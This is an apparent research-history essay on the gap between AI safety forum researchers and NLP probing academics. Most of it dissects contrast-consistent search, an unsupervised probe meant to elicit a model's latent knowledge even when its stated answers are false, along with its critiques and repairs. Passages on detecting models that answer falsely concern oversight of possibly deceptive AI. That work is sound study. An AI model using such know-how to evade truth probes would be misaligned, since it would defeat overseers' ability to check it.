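Members' posts get no review before publication, and non-members' posts get only a quick check of whether they belong on the forum. Any detailed criticism comes afterwards, in comments or reply posts. This can work well. For example, some of the early criticism of contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method for finding truth in a model's activations, appeared on the forums. Comments are also public, whereas most readers never see a paper's conference reviews or experts' private discussions of it.

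ACL conferences review papers before publishing them. Each paper goes to several reviewers, who are not supposed to know who wrote it, and a decision takes months. Reviewers can reject a paper because it repeats earlier work or lacks a baseline. At BlackboxNLP, many of them would themselves have worked on interpretability, and a reviewer would quite likely have asked for a control if a probing paper submitted in 2022 lacked one. On a forum, a missing control might be noticed only if someone who knew the NLP literature happened to read the post, and many NLP researchers did not know that the AI safety probing community existed.

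Membership rules made this less likely still. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021) quotes the forum's application text, which warns that the forum accepts very few new members and suggests posting on LessWrong instead. A researcher wrote the post after the moderators refused him membership following a long and opaque process. He had co-written a review of 70 interpretability papers that was on the forum under his name, but he could not answer comments on it there. That August, the forum made it easier for non-members to submit content. The closed membership kept the quality of discussion high for members, but it also excluded a researcher who had just reviewed the subject for the forum's readers.

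### How much research appeared there, and who could find it

In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues tried to collect the existing alignment literature and counted 2,138 items on the Alignment Forum and 707 on arXiv. These counts probably exaggerate the forum's share of the research, since a forum post may be only a few paragraphs long. They also cover every kind of alignment work, much of which has nothing to do with the insides of models, so they can't show where probing experiments appeared. Still, they support the view that the forum was a major venue for alignment research. So does a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, cited in *Unintentional AI safety research*, in which about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research.

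Kirchner and colleagues thought that researchers used so many outlets in order to exchange ideas quickly, but that this had made the field opaque and difficult for young researchers to enter. The field was presumably even more opaque to academics outside it, because many of them look for earlier work through Google Scholar or a similar index, where forum posts usually don't appear.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka tried to measure the field's growth by searching Web of Science, a database of academic publications. The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024, while "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 934, 1,274 and 1,963 for the same years. They noted that much of the mechanistic work had appeared on blogs and forums, which research databases don't list. Some of the shortfall also arises because many researchers study the same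 things without using the word "mechanistic", and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give probing as an example.

Newer surveys also under-represent forum posts. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a forum user started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classed as AI safety. The author warns that this method under-represents blog posts and anything that isn't on arXiv. Measuring the split between the two communities by counting citations will miss forum posts in the same way.

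All this helps to explain why NLP researchers didn't know about the safety researchers' work, but not why safety researchers didn't know about theirs. ACL puts its papers online for free, most of the well-known probing papers were also on arXiv, and each paper's reference list led to the others. A safety researcher who searched for "probing classifier" in 2022 could have found Belinkov's review in minutes.

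### Why researchers stayed away from conferences

In his LessWrong post *Publish or perish* (2023), the machine learning professor David Krueger recounts urging AI safety researchers outside academia to publish in machine learning venues. They first told him that it would be a lot of work, and unnecessary, because everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Krueger replied that people they didn't know might have valuable expertise. They agreed but said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. When he suggested that they learn or hire someone to help, they said they were all too busy and nobody wanted to.

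Krueger describes this as a stylised account of a few conversations, so the wording is his. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, later listed the replies as three quoted reasons, which makes them look more like survey results than they are. But other people have given similar reasons under their own names. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and compared three months in frontier AI to three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who now runs ARC, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't spend time writing.

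Several commenters on Krueger's post defended the forums. One, who had moved from neuroscience, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown". Another argued that getting results into a machine learning conference would at least halve some people's useful research output, a very bad trade in the commenter's view.

This justification has some merit, because peer review in computer science has serious problems. Transformer reports that overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT, and that ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, has condemned the practice. For someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years, several months is a lot of time to give up for a review of that quality. But these reasons for not writing papers don't justify not reading them.

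### The fear of helping the wrong people

Some researchers also worried that publishing interpretability research could do harm. A better understanding of language models might help people build more powerful ones, and AI might become dangerous before anyone knew how to make it safe. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, 2023) sets out the arguments on both sides. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a paper on H3, a new language model architecture, helped prompt the discussion. People in AI safety were concerned that interpretability research had contributed to H3, though the commenter didn't think the paper should change anyone's mind much in either direction.

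Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways in which interpretability might speed up AI progress. It might directly produce an insight that improves models, give someone else the idea for an improvement, or make ordinary development faster by showing engineers what a model has learned. They knew of no case of the first and two of the second, both papers on new capabilities whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads had been a core motivation. They thought most progress had historically come from high-level insights and trial and error, and that interpretability had contributed very little. This did not entirely reassure them, since interpretability might have been harmless only because it wasn't yet very useful, and tools good enough to help with safety would probably also help with capabilities.

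Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case how widely to share work. A researcher can send a document privately to a few trusted people, post it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, put it on arXiv, or submit it to a conference, and each step takes more effort and reaches a wider audience. They suggested starting with a small trusted group if the work had a high potential to advance capabilities, and publishing widely if it didn't.

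Hobbhahn and Chan also collected other people's opinions. Nate Soares, a prominent alignment researcher, would have liked a large interpretability community that shared research freely, but only among its members. One commenter called Anthropic's Transformer Circuits work great but thought publishing it had probably been pretty harmful, and preferred invitation-only workshops. Neel Nanda disagreed and wanted a large field that included academics. He thought that research too harmful to publish was mostly not worth doing.

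Hobbhahn and Chan recommended publishing a good deal in this post, although Saphra and Wiegreffe cite it as an example of alignment researchers arguing against publication. Soares and some of the commenters did make that argument. Hobbhahn and Chan thought mechanistic interpretability was especially well suited to academic venues because it was less speculative than other safety work and overlapped with established fields. They also named probing as a technique that seemed to carry less risk, since methods for detecting things inside a model rarely have major implications for how to build one. Fear of advancing capabilities may therefore explain why some work on circuits stayed private, but it doesn't explain well why anyone would keep a probing result from NLP researchers.

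### The case for publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan listed several benefits of publication. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, and they can't build on work they haven't seen. Newcomers without connections depend on public papers to learn the field and get noticed. Researchers who know that strangers will read their work also put more effort into explaining it and checking the findings. Academics seldom treat even a very good blog post as research, so Hobbhahn and Chan regarded arXiv as the minimum for anyone who wanted academic recognition.

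Krueger went further and suggested that funders should make their money conditional on legible output. He also offered a less charitable explanation for the reluctance to publish. In his view, not publishing protects researchers from competition, because people who want to work on the same problem have to ask them about it, and nobody with more experience turns up to criticise the work or do it better. When commenters objected that people's stated reasons were their real ones, Krueger replied that he was describing incentives, not accusing anyone of bad motives. The objection has some merit, since the posts were public and anyone could read them without asking. But his point about competition is plausible, because people with more experience of the method were unlikely to come across the posts.

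In reply to Krueger, a commenter who wrote for both forums and peer-reviewed outlets warned that it is easy to believe you are making real progress when reviewers would quickly demolish the work "as duplicative of work you're unaware of". This warning is directly relevant to the later complaints about probing. Another commenter complained of breathtaking ignorance of existing work in relevant fields. These people were sympathetic to AI safety and were writing on LessWrong, so the charge of reinvention did not come only from NLP researchers defending their own field.

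Some researchers compromised by putting papers on arXiv without submitting them anywhere. This made the work easier to find and cite and avoided the delay of peer review, but provided little of its feedback. In 2022, however, arXiv's moderators twice rejected Nanda's study of grokking (a small network's sudden shift from memorising its training data to solving the task in general), first as a printout of the forum post and then after he had it typeset like a normal paper. A paper based on the work appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2023. By then the blog version had reached many academics who study interpretability, because Nanda's Twitter thread about it had gone viral.

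### Obstacles on the academic side

Academics did not make it easy for alignment researchers to join them. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The forums probably reinforced this, since they hosted posts about transhumanism alongside careful experiments. A commenter on Krueger's post had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and took that as a bad sign. Others found too little code or mathematics to judge whether the claims were right.

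Machine learning researchers had also paid little attention to NLP. Saphra analysed the proceedings of ICML 2020 and found that more than three times as many papers cited CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. She and Wiegreffe write that people at the time treated image classification as core machine learning and language as an application. The count is a rough measure, because NLP researchers also publish elsewhere (Yossi Adi and colleagues' early probing paper appeared at ICLR) and because it isn't specific to interpretability. But it suggests that someone trained in machine learning before 2020 could easily have learned very little about ACL research, regardless of their views on AI risk.

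When mechanistic interpretability researchers began submitting to conferences, they mostly chose general machine learning ones. A reviewer at ICML or ICLR was less likely than one at BlackboxNLP to know the literature on control tasks. So even if everyone had followed Krueger's advice to submit to "ML venues", reviewers might not have told them about Hewitt and Liang's work.

ACL's anonymity rules discouraged some mechanistic interpretability researchers from submitting papers. ACL did not let authors post a preprint under their own names in the month before the submission deadline or while the paper was under review, so researchers used to publishing results as soon as they were ready would have to wait months. ACL dropped the restriction in 2024, and Saphra and Wiegreffe welcomed the change. But the restriction can't have been the main obstacle, because before 2023 most mechanistic interpretability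 researchers weren't submitting papers to any conference, including those without such a rule. In slides from November 2024, after the change, Saphra and Wiegreffe still reported that members of that community rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations.

### What newcomers learned to read

By the early 2020s, people could enter AI safety research without going through an academic department. Since 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which matches early-career researchers with mentors, has been an important way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Transformer reports that applications grew about twentyfold in three years. A small group of donors, most with ties to effective altruism, pays for MATS and much of the other training. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than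 $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024.

Transformer's article argues that these arrangements let researchers train, find funding and publish without leaving the community, and that a few ideas can come to dominate as a result. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the criticism comes from within the same network. The article adds little independent evidence about probing, because its account of the NLP researchers' complaints draws on Saphra and Wiegreffe. It does show that a young safety researcher's career depended little on the approval of people who knew the older literature. A trainee whose mentor had also come to the subject through alignment might never hear of Hewitt and Liang, whose work a supervisor in an NLP group would raise with a doctoral student.

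The reading lists that newcomers were most likely to see did not make up for this. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's FAQ page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, pointed out that the suggested reading included nothing on interpretability. A moderator agreed that it needed updating and offered to use whatever paragraph someone sent in. Nanda's 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability discussed the wider field but gave no strict technical definition of how mechanistic interpretability differed from the rest. He wrote that it "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture, research taste and standards of evidence. A reader could easily conclude that the older work was a different kind of research, and less worth their time.

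Saphra and Wiegreffe also observe that popular tutorials and guides often begin their accounts of language model research in 2021 or 2022. Their three examples date from 2023 and 2024, one from the first year and two from the second, so the observation is better evidence about people who joined later than about those who ran the first safety probing experiments in 2022. NLP researchers had published their main controls for probes by the end of 2020, so newcomers who relied on these guides could have missed them.

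## December 2022 to 2024: the dispute over contrast-consistent search

In December 2022, researchers at UC Berkeley and Peking University posted *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which caused great excitement among alignment researchers. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a probe that learns to separate true statements from false ones without labels. This appealed to people worried about ARC's problem, where human labels may be wrong in exactly the cases that matter. ARC had posed a worst-case theoretical problem, but Burns and colleagues thought they could make progress on it by experimenting with existing models.

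### How the method works

A researcher can make a contrast pair from a question such as "Are cats mammals?" by writing it out twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻). One of these texts is true and the other false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which.

The model processes both texts, and the researcher copies its activations at the last token, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). They differ in two obvious ways: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues computed the average activation μ⁺ over all the "Yes" texts and the average μ⁻ over all the "No" texts, then subtracted each average from its own group:

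φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

The probe itself is an ordinary linear one, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b). With no labels to compare its answers to, training instead minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every statement, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

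To answer a question, the method averages the two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))].

A value above 0.5 counts as one answer and a value below 0.5 as the other. The losses don't determine which side means "true", because a probe that labels every statement incorrectly is just as consistent and confident as one that labels every statement correctly.

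### What the experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and common-sense questions, all rewritten as choices between two answers. They left one model, T0, out of their averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
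| Top principal component | 70.1% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

Zero-shot means asking the model the question directly, and calibration shifts the threshold so that the model gives each answer half the time. The top principal component method is simpler and uses no labels. It takes the difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) for each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and classifies each pair by its position along that direction. Logistic regression is the usual supervised probe, and Burns and colleagues treated it as a ceiling.

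CCS was therefore four points more accurate than asking the model, and it closed about a quarter of the gap to the supervised probe. But Burns and colleagues mainly wanted a method that would still work when a model's answers were false, so they also tested it with several wrongly answered questions placed before the real one. For UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence is limited because the misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other models, and because a footnote reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

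A better argument that CCS had found something general was that its probes worked on datasets they weren't trained on. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

### The better of two labellings

Contrast-consistent search does not determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on the test set and reported the higher accuracy, which they disclosed in a single sentence. They described a way to identify the "true" side without labels, using conjunctions, but did not use it in their evaluations.

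Suppose a test set has 100 questions and someone answers by flipping a coin. The number of correct answers, X, averages 50. The reported score, however, is the larger of X and 100 − X, so a run with 46 right answers counts as 54. The average score is

50 + E|X − 50| ≈ 50 + 4 = 54%.

The advantage shrinks as the test set grows. Nine of the ten datasets had 400 test questions, on which coin flips would score about 52% on average.

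This rule can make a random direction in activation space look accurate. If true and false statements form separate clusters, a random direction may separate them fairly well by luck, and it is equally likely to have the labels the right way round or backwards. A direction that scores 25% with one labelling scores 75% with the other, and the rule always reports 75%. Averaged over many random directions, accuracy would be 50% if the labelling were fixed in advance, but the rule can give a much higher average. A larger test set doesn't remove this effect, as it would if each classification were an independent coin flip.

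The rule also made the comparison with other methods unfair, because under it CCS can't score below 50% on a difficult dataset, while zero-shot answers and supervised probes can. A handful of labelled training examples would have been enough to choose the labelling, but the paper could not then have called the whole procedure unsupervised.

Burns and colleagues also used labels to balance their datasets, so that each answer was correct half the time. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), a forum post, showed that CCS can do worse when the training questions are unbalanced. Someone with unlabelled questions wouldn't know whether they were balanced.

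### Fabien Roger's random directions

In March 2023, Fabien Roger published *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* on the Alignment Forum. He reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, an ordinary text-prediction model, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. He then applied the original scoring rule to untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75% accuracy on some of these datasets.

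Roger concluded that researchers should compare CCS with random probes instead of with 50%. Burns agreed in the comments but pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still eliminates four-fifths of the errors. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both points are fair. Roger's experiment makes a score of 75% less impressive, but it doesn't show that CCS found nothing, since he also found that CCS did better than luck could explain. Roger also confirmed that a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate ones.

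In his second experiment, Roger tested whether CCS had found the only good direction. He trained a CCS probe, then another constrained to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the first, and continued until he had twenty. On UnifiedQA, average accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% after the first step, and even the twentieth probe was not much worse. Roger took this to mean that a model has many truth-like features, so identifying the one that corresponds to its beliefs might be hard.

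This inference is doubtful, and a commenter gave a counterexample. If a model stores one quantity in many coordinates, each with a little noise, then every coordinate is a good probe and all of them are orthogonal, but there is only one quantity to find. Burns similarly objected that twenty probes that sort statements into roughly the same two groups are equivalent for his purposes. Another of Roger's results fits this reading. When he removed the single direction joining the average true activation to the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. The twenty probes do show that removing CCS's direction leaves most of the information in place, which makes that direction a poor choice for an ablation experiment, and Burns accepted this.

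Roger found other problems that were easier to settle. On unseen questions, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every input. The paper's opening figure gave a different impression because it showed training data, which the caption did not mention. Burns corrected the caption. On GPT-J, adding a phrase such as "That's right!" to the end of the text greatly reduced CCS's accuracy at the last layer, though a supervised probe still worked there.

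### Scott Emmons on contrast pairs

In May 2023, Scott Emmons argued in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* that CCS worked because of its contrast pairs, rather than the consistency loss that many readers had credited. He cited results from the original CCS paper. The top principal component, which involves no consistency loss, reached 97% of CCS's accuracy, and a clustering method reached 98%.

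Emmons based his percentages on slightly lower scores than those in the paper's current version. They also overstate how well the simple methods perform, because guessing, at 50% accuracy, would reach about 70% of CCS's accuracy. On the current scores, the top principal component achieves 95% of CCS's gain over guessing, which still supports his argument.

He also explained why the two methods agree. Let X and Y be the positions of x⁺ and x⁻ along some direction. After normalisation both average zero, so

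Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when statements lie far from the middle, which resembles confidence. The last term is large when the two halves of a pair lie on opposite sides, which resembles consistency. Finding the direction of greatest variance therefore favors much the same properties as minimizing the CCS loss. Emmons credited this decomposition to Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at EleutherAI.

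Later experiments mostly support Emmons. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS probes on activations from Llama-2-7B, removing either the consistency loss or the confidence loss. On Amazon reviews, the full method scored 93%, compared with 94% without the consistency loss and 67% without the confidence loss. The confidence loss was meant only to prevent a trivial solution, but it mattered much more than the consistency loss because it pushed the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot.

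How closely the top principal component matches CCS depends on where the researcher reads the activations. At the answer word, it matched CCS on most datasets. At the full stop after it, CCS had a median score of 98% on statements about cities, while the top component scored 51% and the second scored 97%. So the contrast pairs had isolated truth well enough for an unsupervised method to find it, but truth wasn't always the most prominent difference.

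### Levinstein and Herrmann on negation

Burns and colleagues often illustrated CCS with a plain statement and its negation, but most of their experiments used longer prompts, such as a film review followed by "positive" or "negative". In the summer of 2023, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on plain statements and their negations in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They built pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and trained CCS probes on activations from LLaMA 30B.

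The losses were low, between 0.003 and 0.013 at the three layers they reported in detail, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one, although only about half of each group was true. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which kept the loss low because its outputs were consistent and confident, even though they did not track truth.

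Normalisation was supposed to prevent this, but Robert Huben's December 2022 forum post, *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, explained why it might not. For example, a feature might equal +1 for 95% of the "Yes" texts and −1 for the rest, with the reverse for the "No" texts. Subtracting the group averages, +0.9 and −0.9, leaves a typical "Yes" text at +0.1 and a typical "No" text at −0.1. Both groups now average zero, but the sign still shows which group a text belongs to 95% of the time, and a probe with large weights can turn that small difference into confident predictions. Huben emailed Burns about this and was satisfied with his reply that the method seemed to work in practice without finding "weirder features like this". Six months later, Levinstein and Herrmann found a failure of this kind.

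They also tested supervised probes, following a 2023 method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Probes trained on affirmative statements about other subjects classified scientific facts with about 82% accuracy. On negated scientific facts, accuracy dropped to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding all the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

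A score below 50% suggests that the probe was partly tracking whether the statement would be true without the "not". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) addressed this problem by modelling truth together with polarity (whether a statement contains a negation). Its classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes how general the negation failure is, and finds that generalisation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. So the failure on negation was a real defect of those probes on that model, and later researchers could largely repair it.

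Levinstein and Herrmann's other argument is harder to answer with a better dataset. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1. If P is "commonly believed", a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" is therefore coherent, and coherence alone cannot distinguish it from a probe for truth. Checking more of the laws of probability would rule out some properties but leave many others.

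### Farquhar's proof and the distractors

In December 2023, a group at Google DeepMind turned this worry into a theorem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of dividing questions into two groups achieves a perfect CCS loss. Let h(q) be 0 or 1 according to any rule at all, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

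p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The averaged prediction is ½[h + h] = h, so the probe answers every question according to the arbitrary rule. By a second theorem, which uses a symmetrical version of the confidence loss, any probe, perfect or not, can be converted into another with the same loss that makes any chosen predictions.

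As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems show only that such probes exist. These probes may not be linear, and training may not find them. Burns and colleagues had claimed that few other features *in a language model* were likely to satisfy the consistency conditions, which is an empirical claim that algebra can't refute. The proof does show that a low CCS loss is not in itself a reason to think a probe has found knowledge, so if CCS does find truth, something other than the loss must explain why.

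To test what influences CCS, Farquhar and colleagues added a distracting word to the end of film review prompts, "Banana" for a random half and "Shed" for the rest. They then trained 50 CCS probes on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%, while many of the probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The top principal component and another clustering method also separated the prompts by the added word.

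*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) offers a possible explanation for why the added word doesn't cancel out, even though both halves of a contrast pair end in it. If the model has a direction that is active for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", then only the "positive" half activates it on "Banana" questions, and only the "negative" half does on "Shed" questions. The direction has the same average across the "positive" halves as across the "negative" halves, so subtracting each group's average leaves it in place, and the CCS loss along it is low.

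Adding "Banana" to a dataset is unrealistic, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a character's opinion. Each prompt said that Alice, an expert, thought the review was positive or negative, with the opinion chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers note in a footnote that the probes may have detected only whether the answer word matched the word in Alice's opinion, not what Alice believed.

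A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's view of the text in question. The model received examples in which she classified texts by topic correctly, except for those about companies, which she always misclassified because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer and the rest predicted the right topic, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. The other unsupervised methods remained accurate.

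Schouten and Bloem later found a naturally occurring distractor in COPA, a dataset of questions about cause and effect that Burns and colleagues had used for their opening figure. On Llama-2-7B, the most contrast-consistent direction tracked whether the answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. It did no better than chance at finding the right answer, while the second direction scored 70%. Most of the other datasets didn't have this problem, but a researcher without labels would have had little reason to prefer the second direction for COPA.

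These experiments reflect a disagreement about how many truth-like features a model represents. Burns expected an advanced model to have only a few, perhaps what humans believe and what the model itself believes, so that a little extra information would identify the right one. Huben thought that a model good at role-play might have hundreds. Farquhar and colleagues agreed, because predicting internet text requires tracking what many different groups believe. None of the experiments counted these features in a model that hadn't received a prompt about someone else's opinion, so the question remains open.

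### Cluster normalisation as a repair

Based on this explanation, Laurito and colleagues averaged the two activations in each contrast pair, grouped similar averages with a clustering algorithm, and normalised each group separately. Within the "Banana" group, the unwanted direction has one fixed value in all the "positive" texts and another in all the "negative" ones, so subtracting the group's positive and negative averages removes it. The difference between true and false texts should remain, because averaging a true text with its false partner cancels out that difference, so the clustering algorithm can't sort by it. This last step is an assumption, which they say needs more investigation.

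They tested the method on Mistral-7B, adding random words or Alice's opinion to film reviews.

| Distractor | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

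The repair helped a great deal in three of the four cases, but not when the researchers changed the instructions, where there was no distractor to remove. Telling the model that a careful professor was answering raised CCS accuracy on a set of tricky claims from 66% to 76% with the usual normalisation, and from 65% to 76% with the new one. The probe seemed to detect what the model would say in a particular role, and Laurito and colleagues state that their method doesn't distinguish this from the model's own knowledge.

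They also found that most of the distractor effects were weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Ordinary CCS remained accurate when they repeated the experiment on Alice's dislike of capitalism with three models. Farquhar's most interesting result, in which CCS tracked an opinion that nobody had stated, may therefore depend on the model.

Others tried to improve CCS. Fry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, proposed a different loss that seemed to raise accuracy somewhat. EleutherAI added a requirement that paraphrases receive similar scores, along with an option to use labels, and tested the result on the models that Mallen and colleagues had trained to give wrong answers for "Bob". The researchers measured how well a probe ranked true answers above false ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Across all layers, the best version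 scored 0.648, compared with 0.63 for taking the difference between the average true and false activations. Rewarding negation consistency made the results worse. EleutherAI published the work and described its empirical side as "largely unsuccessful".

### Which critiques had precedents in NLP

Every precedent in the table below was public before the critique appeared.

| Critique | Nearest NLP precedent | Did the critic credit it? | Relation |
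|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained probes (Roger) | Networks with random weights, 2018 | No | Similar purpose, different test |
| Twenty orthogonal probes (Roger) | Iterative nullspace projection, 2020 | Yes | Adaptation |
| Top principal component (Emmons) | Differences between word vectors, 2016 | Yes | Adaptation |
| Negated statements (Levinstein and Herrmann) | German plurals tested on new noun classes, 2019 | No, cited an image example | Same kind of test, new property |
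| Added words and opinions (Farquhar) | An irrelevant letter in the input, 2020 | No | Adaptation |
| Proof about arbitrary features (Farquhar) | Proof about mutual information, 2020 | No | New |
| Whose knowledge the probe finds (Farquhar) | None close | Credited ARC | New |

In their forum posts, Roger and Emmons each credited the work closest to their own. Roger noted that his series of orthogonal probes resembled iterative nullspace projection, the procedure behind amnesic probing. Emmons devoted a section to a 2016 paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, who subtracted one word's vector from the other's in pairs such as "she" and "he" and found that the top principal component of the differences corresponded to gender. Burns and colleagues also cite Bolukbasi's paper, but they cite neither Hewitt and Liang nor Belinkov.

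Roger's random probes, like those of Mallen and colleagues, test the effect of training the probe, whereas the older random-network baseline tests the effect of training the network. Checking the probe's training was more urgent for CCS because the scoring rule could make an untrained probe look good.

Ravichander and colleagues' experiment with an irrelevant letter is the precedent that could have helped most. Anyone who knew the result would have expected activations to contain many irrelevant properties, and might have asked why a search without labels should find truth instead of one of them. But the experiment used a supervised probe trained to detect the letter, so it could not have revealed what Farquhar and colleagues showed, that an unsupervised probe would detect the distractor without being trained to look for it.

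Hewitt and Liang's control tasks would have been less useful than one might think, because they train the probe on arbitrary labels and CCS trains without labels. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random is about the closest equivalent, but it puts the arbitrary label into the text, where the model can represent it.

Farquhar's proof loosely resembles one from NLP, Pimentel and colleagues' proof that mutual information can't reveal what a network learned in training. Both proofs show that too many things satisfy a proposed criterion, but neither follows from the other. Farquhar and colleagues instead compared theirs to a 2019 machine learning result by Francesco Locatello and colleagues on the difficulty of separating the underlying factors in data without supervision.

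The question of whose knowledge a probe finds has little precedent in NLP. Researchers who probed for grammar never had to separate a model's view from a character's, because whether "keys" is plural doesn't depend on who is speaking. ARC had used its "human simulator" to raise the problem, and Huben applied it to CCS within weeks of the CCS paper's release.

### How well forum criticism worked

Forum users quickly found serious faults in the paper. Huben's objections appeared in the same month as the paper, Roger's experiments three months later and Emmons's post two months after that. Burns replied publicly to each of Roger's points and conceded several. Meanwhile, the paper passed peer review and appeared at ICLR in 2023, still with the better-of-two scoring rule and without a random-probe baseline. This is evidence against the view that conference review would have saved alignment researchers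 from these mistakes, though the reviewers were machine learning researchers and not the regulars at BlackboxNLP.

Researchers also took up the forum criticism in formal papers. Farquhar and colleagues cite Huben, Roger and Emmons, and use Roger's random probes as the lower bound in their experiments.

People's impressions of CCS took longer to correct. In January 2024, Lawrence Chan, co-author of the earlier post on whether to publish interpretability research, reviewed the CCS paper as part of LessWrong's annual look back at influential posts. Chan praised Burns for trying a simple experiment when others were sceptical, but judged that the results were somewhat overstated and that plain CCS did not look like a promising way to elicit knowledge. Chan also drew attention to the scoring rule. He had not run any code and relied on collaborators who said that a fairer comparison noticeably reduced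 the headline results without overturning them. One reader replied that many people had dramatically overrated the findings, partly because they misunderstood why the method worked. A later reviewer of Emmons's post admitted that the loss function "had some mystique".

More than a year after the paper appeared, and eight months after Emmons pointed to a table in it, readers were still correcting the same misunderstanding. They did so in comments under a post, which people who knew the paper from its abstract could easily miss.

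Chan's review also shows a limit of this kind of criticism. Chan disclaimed expertise in probing and traced the history of linear probes through image models and general machine learning practice, without mentioning the ACL literature. Forum readers were good at finding errors they could check by rerunning code or rereading a table, but they could point out an older control only if they had heard of it.

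### CCS in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now study CCS more often than they rely on it. Schouten and Bloem trained it from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets. It was almost perfectly reliable on simple statements about cities or translations, but averaged 54% on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and 48% on COPA when they read the activations at the full stop. An average below 50% would have been impossible under the original scoring rule. Their replacement for CCS has an exact solution that doesn't depend on the starting point, and it shows when a dataset contains more than one candidate direction.

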